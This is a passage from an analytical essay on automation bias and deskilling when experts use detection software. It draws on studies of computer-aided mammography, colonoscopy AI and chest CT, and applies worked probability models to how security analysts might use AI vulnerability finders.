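A narrower search is therefore a sensible way to spend 30 seconds when the software usually points to the right place. The drawback is that readers are more likely to miss cancers outside the area they still examine, and these misses will hardly change an average over 75 cancers, most of which the software may have flagged. Gommers acknowledged that relying too much on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers, but thought the risk fairly low because the AI is about as accurate as a radiologist. Accuracy limits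 how often the software misses a cancer, but not what happens when it does, and readers may well trust accurate software more.

Software can widen a reader's search as well as narrow it. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers who saw the software's marks alongside the image found the abnormality sooner but spent longer on the whole image, and their gaze covered more of the lungs. How people search seems to depend on the type of image and on how the software presents its output.

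### When the software suggests an answer

Some newer systems go further than CAD and suggest a judgement to the reader. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such suggestions on 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, which guides what happens next. Each mammogram came with a category that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

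| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did equally well when the suggestions were right, but the more experienced radiologists did better when the suggestions were wrong. Even so, the very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

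These falls overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram and so have no unaided score for comparison. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% correctly alone, an invented figure, then right suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The 60-point difference in the table combines the two effects. A rating that is one category off also counts as wrong, even where it would not change the patient's care.

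Some of the errors were clearly commission errors. When the software suggested too high a category, the researchers scored how far each radiologist leaned towards it. The average score was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine on a ten-point scale and their own skill a two.

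Readers of old CAD, by contrast, dismissed almost all of its false marks. They had plenty of practice because the software put false marks on most films, and they could dismiss one by judging a small patch of tissue harmless. A suggested category is a full assessment, so a reader who rejects it needs a better one to replace it. The severity rating in a vulnerability finder's report is closer to Dratsch's categories than to a CAD mark.

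### Three routes to a missed cancer

It is fairly obvious how a wrong suggestion misleads readers, but less obvious how a missing mark can make an expert overlook something they would otherwise have found. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes three ways this can happen.

The reader may search less. With no marks on the film, the reader looks it over quickly and never sees the tumour.

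The reader may treat the marks as a diagnosis. In this case, the reader decides to recall a woman because of a suspicious patch, then turns on the software and drops the recall because the patch is unmarked. CAD's instructions forbade this because the marks were not meant to show whether a patch the reader had already noticed was dangerous.

The reader may instead raise the threshold for acting. A cautious reader who would recall a woman with a faint, doubtful patch when working alone may want stronger evidence if the software hasn't marked it. This breaks no rule, and the reader may not be aware of it. It can be reasonable, because a clinic can handle only so many recalls and CAD prompts extra ones, some of them false. To keep the total steady, readers have to be stricter about other cases. Alberdi and colleagues point out that readers may overcompensate, or may miss some cancers they would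 have caught alone while missing fewer overall.

In principle, a researcher could tell the three apart by tracking the reader's eyes and asking for a decision before the marks appear.

| Route | Did the reader look at the cancer? | Would the reader have recalled before seeing the marks? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced search | No, or only in passing | No |
| Marks as a diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
| Raised threshold | Yes | No, although the same reader would have done so with no software available |

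The method for the middle column dates from early research on X-rays. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they looked for small lung growths without the help of software. They called a miss a failure of search if the eyes never came near the growth, a failure of recognition if the eyes rested on it for less than 0.6 seconds, and a failure of decision if they rested on it for longer. About 30% of the errors were failures of search, 25% of recognition and 45% of decision. Most of the misses happened after the radiologist had looked straight at the growth, so software could cause many more misses without changing where anyone looks.

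Taib and colleagues favour reduced search as the explanation for their result, writing in a passage Hall quotes that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led to undetected lesions. But pauses became only about 6% less frequent, while readers' catches fell by nearly half. A small change in search could still be enough if readers skipped the spot containing the tumour, but a pause rate for the whole image can't show whether they did. The researchers would need to check whether the readers' eyes reached the cancers they missed. The Dutch researchers sorted missed cancers by Kundel and Nodine's three types and found no clear difference between reading with and without AI. But they counted all missed cancers, so the few that the AI also missed would have had little influence on the result.

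Readers in the British trial also used paper forms to mark each feature that caught their attention and rate how suspicious it was. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) analysed 2,889 of these forms, covering 59 of the 60 cancers, in *CAD in mammography*. When CAD had left a cancer unmarked, readers were less likely to mark it with the software than without it. This is consistent with readers searching less when they had the software, although they may also have left off features they noticed and dismissed. False marks made readers more likely to judge a harmless feature to be cancer, so the marks influenced diagnosis as well as attention.

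The forms also showed that in about 13.5% of the apparently correct recalls, the reader had recalled a woman with cancer because of some other feature and had not identified the cancer itself. This happened 196 times with CAD and 196 times without, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but the trial's sensitivity figures overstate how often readers identified the cancer.

Alberdi and colleagues found signs of the other two routes when they re-examined the trial for their 2004 paper. Readers had chosen among four answers, from a firm "recall" to a firm "no recall", with two doubtful ones in between. Readers who were doubtful about a healthy woman when reading without CAD tended to move towards "no recall" when they read the same case with it. Their answers for women with cancer did not shift in this way. Readers seem to have used the lack of marks to settle their doubts, which the software's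 designers had not intended. This helped with healthy women, but the same habit would turn a doubtful recall into a miss if a woman had a cancer that the software had not marked.

The overall pattern of recalls can't show which route caused the misses. Both the 2004 experiment and Taib's study found fewer recalls of healthy and sick women alike. A raised threshold would have this effect, but so would a shorter search, because a reader who looks less finds fewer suspicious patches, cancerous or not. The evidence is good enough to say that marks affect both attention and judgement, but not how many misses come from each. The difference matters for prevention because a rule that readers must record a decision before seeing the marks would expose those who later drop a recall, but might do nothing about a raised threshold. Alberdi and colleagues also warn that the extra step could make searching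 worse by adding to the time pressure.

### Why "complacency" is a poor summary

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the common view that all of these effects come from complacency, meaning that the user feels safe and stops checking. They argue that the word blames the user for something that may come from the design of the tool. It also implies trust, and they found these effects among readers who said they mistrusted the software.

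A careful, sceptical reader in the British trial could have come to rely on missing marks. One case in three was a cancer. CAD marked so many healthy films that a case with at least one mark had only a 35–40% chance of being cancer, hardly more than a case picked at random. For a case without marks, the chance was somewhere between 8% and 25%. Readers could therefore learn much more from the absence of marks than from their presence. A reader who noticed this, and who spent less time on unmarked films or treated doubtful ones as healthy, was making sensible use of the software.

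The same readers then took part in the 2004 experiment, where a third of the unmarked films showed cancer. They gave the lack of marks more weight than it deserved, which is overreliance by definition, but they had no way of knowing that the software had become so much worse. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, raised a similar possibility for ordinary clinics in an editorial on Taib's study, quoted by Hall. She wrote that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the X-ray machine. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of local cases. Such tests could show radiologists that the system's performance had changed, which urging them to be more vigilant would not do.

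Some misses have nothing to do with trust. When a correct mark sits among many obviously false ones, a reader may dismiss the whole cluster and so miss a cancer that the software had found. Marks also take time to examine, which leaves less time for other work in a busy clinic. AuntMinnie reports that in Taib's study, the median reading took 25 seconds when the AI displayed no marks and 34 seconds when it displayed four or more. Alberdi and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that people with a heavy workload rely on a tool they know is unreliable, to save their attention for other tasks.

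Complacency may still account for some misses. People often make less effort when they work in a group, and Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the presence of a tool could have the same effect, however good or bad the user thinks it is. But a manager who assumes that complacency is the only cause will probably respond with warnings and training, which can't reduce the number of false marks or give readers more time.

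### Which readers lose the most

The near-zero average in the British trial could hide gains for some readers and losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, went back to the trial to look for them. They gave each cancer a difficulty score, which was the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They gave each reader a skill score, also from the readings without CAD:

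skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who makes no mistakes scores 1, and one who recalls women at random scores 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers used these two scores to estimate the chance that a given reader would recall a given cancer with and without CAD, and took the difference as the effect of the software.

CAD helped the 44 less skilled readers slightly on the 45 easier cancers, raising their sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most skilled readers' sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers fell by 14.5 points with CAD (3.4 to 25.7). The software had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 hardest. Without CAD, the six best readers recalled the hardest cancers 40% of the time and the other readers 29%. A fall of 14.5 points would take the best readers to about 26%, slightly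 below the other readers' unaided rate.

Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They chose the cutoffs between easy and hard cancers, and between more and less skilled readers, after seeing where the effects appeared, which tends to exaggerate differences. The 14.5-point loss also amounts to only about 13 decisions, out of the 89 that six readers recorded on 15 cancers without CAD. Those six were selected because they did well without CAD, so some may have been lucky and would have done worse on any second reading. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, because skill scores were only weakly related to sensitivity. It is also unclear whether missing marks caused the loss, since the researchers found no significant effect in either group when they looked separately at cancers that CAD had marked correctly and those it had not.

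Some evidence from outside medicine supports the idea that software errors harm skilled people more. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, cite an experiment by Galletta and colleagues with spelling and grammar checkers. When the checker failed to flag an error, people with better language skills suffered more than people with weaker ones.

Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, found that experience protected radiologists from the AI's mistakes. The two results are compatible because the mistakes were different. Dratsch's radiologists had to resist a wrong answer, which is easier for someone with a firm view of their own. Povyakalo's readers had to find hard cancers mostly without help from the software, so its misses could only hurt readers who would have found those cancers alone. The studies also differed in what they measured. Dratsch's used years of practice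 and Povyakalo's used accuracy on a test, and more experienced readers are not necessarily more accurate.

Taib's readers were highly experienced, yet their performance on the cancers the AI missed still fell by 32 points. Less specialised readers may have more to gain from AI. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study, published a week after Taib's, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. If security work follows the same pattern, a vulnerability finder would help a team's weaker analysts most on the flaws it reports, and would mainly harm the work of the few people able to find the flaws it misses.

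## How the misses of tool and analyst combine

An analyst who uses an AI vulnerability finder may catch fewer of the flaws the tool misses but still find more flaws in total, because the tool points out others. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often the tool misses flaws, and on how well the analyst does both when the tool finds a flaw and when it misses one. Strigini and colleagues expressed this as a formula, using methods that engineers had developed to make software more reliable.

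For critical systems, engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping that one version will be right where another is wrong. If two versions each failed on one input in a thousand, and failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, explain that engineers cannot assume independence because some inputs are hard for every team. For example, a flight control program is more likely to fail when the plane is landing in wind shear than when it is in level flight. If one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

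### If the tool leaves the search alone

Strigini and colleagues begin with the procedure that CAD's designers intended, in which the reader searches the films alone and then checks the marks. A cancer goes unnoticed only if both the reader and the software overlook it. The reader may also notice a cancer, or have a mark point to it, and wrongly judge it harmless. The chance of missing a cancer is therefore

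P(both overlook it) + P(at least one notices it, but the reader judges it harmless)

The first part depends on whether the same cases are hard for both:

P(both overlook it) = P(tool overlooks it) × P(reader overlooks it) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the cases that are hard for the tool are of average difficulty for the analyst. It is positive if both tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

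Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, 50 plain and 50 subtle. All the numbers in this example are invented averages, so some may be fractions.

| | Plain flaws | Subtle flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Tool misses | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Unaided analyst misses | 7.5 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Both miss, working separately | 0.75 | 29.25 | 30 |

Of 100 flaws, the tool misses 50 and the unaided analyst misses 40. If these misses were independent, 20 flaws would be missed by both, but 30 are, so the covariance is 0.10. The analyst finds 60% of all flaws but only 40% of the ones the tool misses, because most of those are subtle.

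The British trial of CAD shows the same pattern. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, report that readers working without the software missed 14% of the cancers it marked correctly and 57% of those it missed. CAD missed about a quarter of the cancers and unaided readers missed 24.7%. If these misses had been independent, about 6% of the cancers would have been missed by both, but 14.3% were.

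That figure is also the best result CAD could have achieved in the trial without making readers better at finding the cancers it missed. To reach it, readers would have had to recall every cancer CAD marked and keep recalling every cancer they caught alone. With CAD they missed 24.2%, or about 300 more misses than that ideal. About 280 of those were cancers that CAD had marked correctly but readers did not recall. In this trial, CAD fell short of its potential mostly because readers did not act on correct marks, and only slightly because they missed more of the cancers it had failed to mark. Analysts should accept a finder's real findings more readily if it attaches a working demonstration.

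When the same flaws are hard for both the finder and the analyst, it is also easy to overestimate how safe a program is. An analyst who assumes that the finder's misses are independent of their own would expect 20 flaws to remain in the invented program, when 30 do. Economists and computer scientists call this mistake correlation neglect. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people who make this mistake always benefit from an AI whose evidence overlaps little with their own, but a weak AI with moderate overlap can leave them worse off than no AI. According to *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), someone who weighed both sources correctly would always do at least as well as either alone. Both models concern how people weigh evidence they already have, so they leave out the possibility that an analyst stops looking for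 it.

Different people and methods may miss different faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the covariance formula to an experiment with simulated railway-signalling programs in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. Each of the two programs contained eight planted faults. Twenty-seven computer science students looked for them by reading the code, and 36 others by running the programs.

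| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, from the actual results | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Two code checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |

In the second program, checkers and testers tended to miss different faults. For example, 15% of the checkers missed one fault, compared with 94% of the testers. Pairing a checker with a tester therefore left fewer faults undetected than if their misses had been independent, and fewer than pairing two checkers. The students worked separately, so seeing someone else's results could not have made anyone search less well.

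### If the tool changes the search

Readers may not keep their own search separate from the marks, so Strigini and colleagues also give a version that allows for influence:

P(human fails) = P(human fails | tool succeeds) × P(tool succeeds) + P(human fails | tool fails) × P(tool fails)

The vertical bar means "given that", and the human fails if their final decision, made with the tool's output, misses a real target. The formula holds whether the tool helps people, harms them or has no effect. However, researchers can't fill it in from separate tests of the person and the tool. They have to measure both human failure rates while the tool is in use, as the 2004 experiment was originally designed to do.

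The two rates can differ widely even if the tool has no influence. In the British trial, readers using CAD missed 12.4% of the cancers it marked correctly and 59.4% of those it missed, a gap of 47 points. But the gap was still 43 points when they read without CAD and could not have known what it had marked. Most of the gap therefore came from some cancers being harder for both the readers and CAD to detect. Strigini and colleagues warn against treating such a gap as a measure of dependence on the tool.

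CAD did have some influence on readers' decisions. Alberdi and colleagues looked at cancers on which a reader decided differently with and without CAD. When CAD had marked the cancer, the decision with CAD was better 147 times and worse 113 times. When CAD had missed it, the decision with CAD was better 73 times and worse 89 times. The difference between the results for marked and missed cancers is unlikely to be chance, but it is much smaller than the effect in the 2004 experiment.

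### When the total rises and the search gets worse

In the earlier invented example of a program with 100 flaws, the tool reports 50, and the analyst confirms 95% of those, or 47.5. If the analyst still catches 40% of the other 50, the pair finds 67.5 flaws, compared with 60 for the analyst alone. If the analyst relies on the tool and catches only 20% of the other 50, the pair finds 57.5, fewer than the analyst would find without the tool.

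With *Se* again standing for the tool's sensitivity, write *c* for the share of its real findings that the analyst confirms, *h* for the share of tool-missed flaws that the analyst catches, and *U* for the share of all flaws that the analyst finds unaided. The pair finds

*c* × *Se* + *h* × (1 − *Se*)

Setting this equal to *U* gives the break-even rate:

*h* = (*U* − *c* × *Se*) / (1 − *Se*)

The break-even catch rate here is (0.60 − 0.475) / 0.50, or 25%. If the analyst catches less than a quarter of the flaws the tool misses, the pair finds fewer flaws than the analyst would alone.

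Now suppose the tool finds 80 of the 100 flaws and the other numbers stay the same.

| Tool finds | Analyst catches, of tool-missed flaws | Confirmed tool findings | Tool-missed flaws caught | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | – | – | 60 |
| 50 | 40% | 47.5 | 20 | 67.5 |
| 50 | 20% | 47.5 | 10 | 57.5 |
| 80 | 40% | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| 80 | 20% | 76 | 4 | 80 |

With the better tool, the confirmed findings alone come to 76, so the total cannot fall below 60 even if the analyst never looks at the remaining code. The break-even formula gives a negative number, so no amount of overreliance could cancel the gain. With these rates, the result is negative once the tool finds more than about 63% of the flaws.

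The analyst in the last row, however, catches only four of the 20 flaws the tool missed, while a search as good as before would catch eight. A manager who saw the total rise from 60 to 80 would be right to keep the tool but wrong to conclude that the analyst was searching as well as before. The better the tool, the less a manager can learn from its users' totals about how well they search. The table may also overstate how many flaws the analyst catches, because a better tool probably leaves harder flaws behind, and even a careful analyst might catch fewer than 40% of those.

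How much the four lost flaws matter depends on their severity as well as their number. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method can find many faults and still do little for reliability if those faults rarely cause failures, so they also weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail. A security team could weight flaws by the damage an attacker could do with them. If the four lost flaws were all missing ownership checks that exposed customers' invoices, they might outweigh many of the 20 extra flaws found.

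### How the mix of cases changes the average

Strigini and colleagues use an example to show why a trial's average may not apply in a clinic. Their numbers are also made up, but realistic in size.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the clinic | 90% | 10% |
| Tool misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the tool succeeds | 14% | 40% |
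| Reader misses when the tool fails | 18% | 90% |

Readers using the tool miss 14.3% of easy cancers and 60.5% of difficult ones. The same readers and tool miss 23.5% of all cancers in the trial but only 18.9% in the clinic, because a larger share of the trial's cancers are difficult.

The example also shows which improvements to a tool are worthwhile. Cutting the tool's misses on easy cancers to a tenth of their current number barely changes the clinic's overall miss rate, from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on easy cancers when the tool fails. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers the rate to 17.1%, even though these are only a tenth of the cases. With a perfect tool, the miss rate would still be 16.6%, because readers miss some cancers that the tool has marked. For similar reasons, Alberdi and colleagues suggested that CAD's makers might tune it towards the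 cancers that readers tend to miss, even if its average accuracy stayed the same.

The results of the 2004 experiment also depended on its unusually high share of software misses. Reweighting the detection rates that Alberdi and colleagues reported for each kind of cancer estimates what they would have found with fewer misses. The calculation below keeps the same ratio of unmarked to wrongly marked cancers.

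| Share of cancers the software missed | Found with CAD | Found without CAD | Gap | Gap if both groups had done equally well on correctly marked cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds, as tested | 52% | 68% | 16 points | 12 points |
| One-quarter, as in the earlier trial | 70% | 82% | 11 points | 5 points |
| One-tenth | 77% | 87% | 10 points | 2 points |

The last column removes the two groups' nine-point difference on correctly marked cancers, which may have had nothing to do with the software. CAD users' detection rate for the cancers that the software missed would still be about 18 points lower. But if the software missed only a tenth of all cancers, this loss would lower the overall detection rate by about two points, which a trial could easily fail to detect.

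A different mix of marked and unmarked cancers can even turn a benefit into a harm. In the British trial, readers with CAD missed 1.6 percentage points fewer of the cancers it marked and 2.3 points more of those it did not. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are accurate, CAD is slightly helpful when it misses less than about 41% of the cancers and slightly harmful when it misses more. If it missed two-thirds of them, as in the 2004 experiment, the same readers would miss about one point more of all cancers with CAD than without it.

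The railway experiment found a similar reversal in software. A quarter of the planted faults involved the labels for sections of a train's route. Code checkers missed 70% of these faults and testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. Overall, checkers did better, missing 43% of the faults while testers missed 48%. If half the faults had involved route labels, testers would have done better, missing 42% while checkers missed 52%. An experiment with vulnerability finders could likewise favour the tool or the analyst depending on which flaws its designers planted.

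These recombinations assume people behave the same way when the mix changes. Strigini and colleagues think this is reasonable for small changes but doubtful for large ones. Readers may pay less attention if they notice that a tool has improved, or they may learn to recognise the cases where it fails.

### False alarms and lost skill

The formulas so far count only real flaws, but an analyst also spends time on false reports. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), between 55% and 82% of each AI agent's findings were valid, compared with 100% for most of the human testers. A finder that reports 50 real flaws would produce about 61 reports in total if 82% were valid and about 91 if 55% were.

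Suppose an analyst has 120 hours and needs an hour to check each report. Checking the more accurate finder's reports leaves 59 hours to search the rest of the code, while checking the less accurate finder's reports leaves 29. If the analyst can catch 40% of the tool-missed flaws in 59 hours, and catches are proportional to time, 29 hours are enough for about 20%. The catch rate falls as much as in the earlier example, but here the analyst has not trusted the tool too much or searched carelessly, so a low catch rate alone does not prove overreliance. A finder with few false reports could also raise the catch rate by leaving the analyst more time to look for the flaws it misses.

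There is some evidence from mammography that poor computer marks affect how radiologists search the rest of the image. *Computer Aided Detection*, an overview by Alberdi and colleagues, describes an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which seven radiologists read mammograms without marks and with four sets of marks of varying quality. When the marks missed more cancers and included more false alarms, the radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas.

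An analyst who checks reports also rejects some real findings. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models an analyst who can review only a limited number of an AI system's alerts. More review always removes more false alarms, but it can reduce the number of real attacks detected, because an imperfect analyst sometimes dismisses a true alert. In the invented program, these losses are the 5% of real findings that the analyst rejects.

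Overreliance lowers *h*, the share of flaws missed by the tool that the analyst catches with the tool running, but it need not change *U*, the share of all flaws the analyst would find unaided. Deskilling lowers *U* and probably *h*. It may also lower *c* if the analyst becomes worse at recognising a real finding.

A fall in *U* makes the tool look better. Take the pair that found 57.5 flaws when the analyst could find 60 alone. If the analyst's unaided total falls to 45 after some years while the pair's stays the same, a comparison with and without the tool will show a gain of 12.5 flaws instead of a loss of 2.5. The company might conclude that the tool had become more valuable, even though the difference came from the analyst getting worse.

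The two kinds of decline may also make each other worse. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people who rely more on an AI when it outperforms them, and whose own skill drifts towards a default level when they don't practise. In this model, two people with the same AI can end up with very different skills, depending on how skilled and reliant they were at the start. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) describes a case in which reliance grows and performance stays high with the tool but collapses without it. Both models assume that unused skill decays, so they show what would follow from deskilling but not whether it happens to analysts.

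## Whether unaided skill declines after using a tool

Most mammography studies measured readers while the software was available, so they can show overreliance but not deskilling. For example, the readers in Taib's study did their unaided reading before they used the AI, not after months of using it.

In Lehman and colleagues' data, the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without caught 89.6% of cancers without it, slightly more than the 87.3% for all mammograms read without CAD. This indirect comparison shows no obvious decline in their unaided skill from using CAD. But nobody had measured how well they read before they first used it, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed.

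No study appears to have tested unaided mammogram reading before and after readers used a tool. *Augmentation or erosion*, which draws on searches up to August 2026, cites only one study as evidence that doctors lose unaided skill, and that study concerns colonoscopy. The closest test in radiology used chest scans.

### Rereading old chest scans

In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied three senior radiologists who had reported 980 chest CT scans before they had any AI for such scans. The radiologists then used AI for about 26 months to find lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancer. When they stopped, each reread their own old scans without AI, then again after three months of working without it.

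| Reading, always without AI | Scans with a nodule reported |
|---|---|
| Original report, before any AI use | 37.8% |
| After about 26 months of AI use | 26.5% |
| After three more months without AI | 43.2% |

The scans were the same each time, so a change of patients can't explain the drop. Most of the difference came from nodules of 5 mm or less. However, Wu and colleagues had no independent record of which scans contained nodules, so they could not tell whether the radiologists had missed real nodules or reported fewer false ones.

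The first reading was also a clinical report on a real patient, while the later two were research exercises using only the images. Radiologists may search less hard when no patient is waiting for the result. That could explain the drop at the second reading but not the rise at the third, which was done under the same conditions. However, the radiologists had seen the scans again three months before the third reading, and they may have guessed what the researchers were counting. The study had only three radiologists and no comparison group that had never used AI, so it does little more than justify further research.

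### The decline in Poland

Better evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the live video around anything that resembles a polyp. The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 314,872 colonoscopies in which each additional percentage point in this rate was associated with about a 3% lower risk of cancer.

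In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years' experience on average. The centres installed AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare examinations in the three months before installation with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

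| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reason for examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89).

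All of the decline was in less advanced adenomas. This is somewhat reassuring, since advanced ones are closer to becoming cancer. But the doctors found only about 49 advanced adenomas before AI and 41 after, so the study could have missed a substantial change.

The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists, who account for roughly two-thirds of the overall decline. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. At one centre the rate fell 12 points from 39.7%. At the other three together it fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could also be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the rate may have fallen furthest at the centres where it started highest because unusually high rates tend to drift back towards the average. That would explain why the rate fell more at some centres than at others, but not why the average for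 all four fell.

The result depends heavily on which 19 doctors took part, because they changed by such different amounts. The statistical model accounted for some doctors usually finding more adenomas than others, but apparently not for doctors responding differently to AI, so the published interval is probably too narrow.

### What happened on the days with AI

On days when they used AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was more than on AI-free days in the same months but less than the 28.4% before they had the software, though that shortfall could be due to chance. The result is odd because Spadaccini and colleagues cite an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.

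Budzyń and colleagues conclude that many trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the same doctors work both with and without it. If using AI makes these doctors worse when they work without it, the trials compare AI with a weakened version of ordinary practice.

A double-blind study by Sinonquel and colleagues, which Spadaccini and colleagues also describe, fits this idea. A second observer watched the AI's output because the endoscopists couldn't see it, and the AI raised the detection rate by only 1.1 points. The endoscopists had no AI marks to rely on, so they had less reason to relax their search. They may also have searched harder than usual because somebody was watching.

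A simpler possible explanation for the low detection rate on AI days is that patients who came after the software arrived had fewer adenomas. Detection would then have fallen on days with and without AI, and AI would have made up part of the difference. The figures for AI days can't distinguish this from deskilling.

### No clear change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Before the study, six experienced doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at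 least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it but made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group clearly lost or gained skill between the first phase and the last. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for experienced doctors and 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for inexperienced ones.

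The inexperienced doctors' rise from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly reflects a change in who did the examinations rather than learning. The three who found the fewest polyps at the start performed 299 of the group's 678 examinations in the first phase and only 56 of 476 in the last. Adjusting for which doctor did each examination removes almost all of the rise.

### Why the two studies differ

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
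|---|---|---|
| What counted as a success | Any adenoma | Any polyp that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or more |
| When doctors worked without AI | On AI-free days, while still using it on others | After using it had ended |
| AI-assisted examinations per doctor | About 40 | About 180 |
| Detection before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Much of the disagreement could come from differences in what the studies measured. The Polish decline was in less advanced adenomas, many of which are small, and the additional nodules that Wu's radiologists missed were mainly 5 mm or smaller. Pedersen and colleagues did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. If AI users stop noticing the smallest targets first, both colonoscopy studies could be right. The Norwegian measure also depends on doctors' estimates of polyp size, which vary a good deal between doctors.

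Pedersen and colleagues favour an explanation based on timing. Working without AI may be harder the day after working with it, and the effect may wear off. The doctors in the Polish study still had the tool on other days, although The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* describes the study as a test of what happened when it was taken away. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Wu's radiologists recovered over three months, which also fits this account.

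A Japanese study found no decline in unaided adenoma detection across 4,712 matched cases. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, tracked detection from 2021 to 2023 at a hospital where AI was installed in half of the endoscopy rooms, so examinations with and without AI went on side by side, much as in Poland. The study covered 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI continued to improve in examinations without it, and the others stayed about the same.

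Doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide some loss of skill from using AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

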